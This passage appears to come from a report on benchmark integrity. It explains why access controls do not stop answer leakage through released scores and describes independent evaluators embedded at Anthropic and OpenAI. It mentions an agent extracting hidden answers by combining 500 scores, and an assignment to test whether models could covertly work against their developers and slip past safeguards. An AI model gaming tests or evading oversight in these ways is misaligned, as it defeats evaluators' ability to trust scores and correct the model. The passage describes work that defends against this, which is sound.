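None of these tools stops leakage through scores, because they only control access to the file, and the key holder deliberately releases scores that contain information about it. The agent in the earlier coin-toss example reached about 71% by combining 500 scores, without ever opening the answers. It would have done equally well if the file had been hashed, protected by a split key and scored inside an enclave. However, a split key can help limit the number of scores if the enclave needs fresh approval from two of the three parties for each one.

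### Evaluators inside the companies

A key holder outside the company can't see whether the company kept the test prompts, trained on them or ran a benchmark a hundred times before publishing one score, but an outsider with access to internal records could. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress. His first step was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

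Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

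Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, gives the evaluators more independence. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

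On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.
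- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Transluce's assignment is a six-week pilot at OpenAI's offices, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get the same access as employees. OpenAI gives each group the material its assessment requires, which can include training data, test data and source code.

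These assignments are mostly about safety, and none is an audit of benchmark scores. But an evaluator with access to the training data could check whether it contains hidden questions. Bringing the questions into the company would create a new leak, so the key holder could send hashes of distinctive passages instead. The evaluator would hash passages from the training data in the same way and look for matches. This would find only exact copies, since a reworded question or a reformatted puzzle has a different hash.
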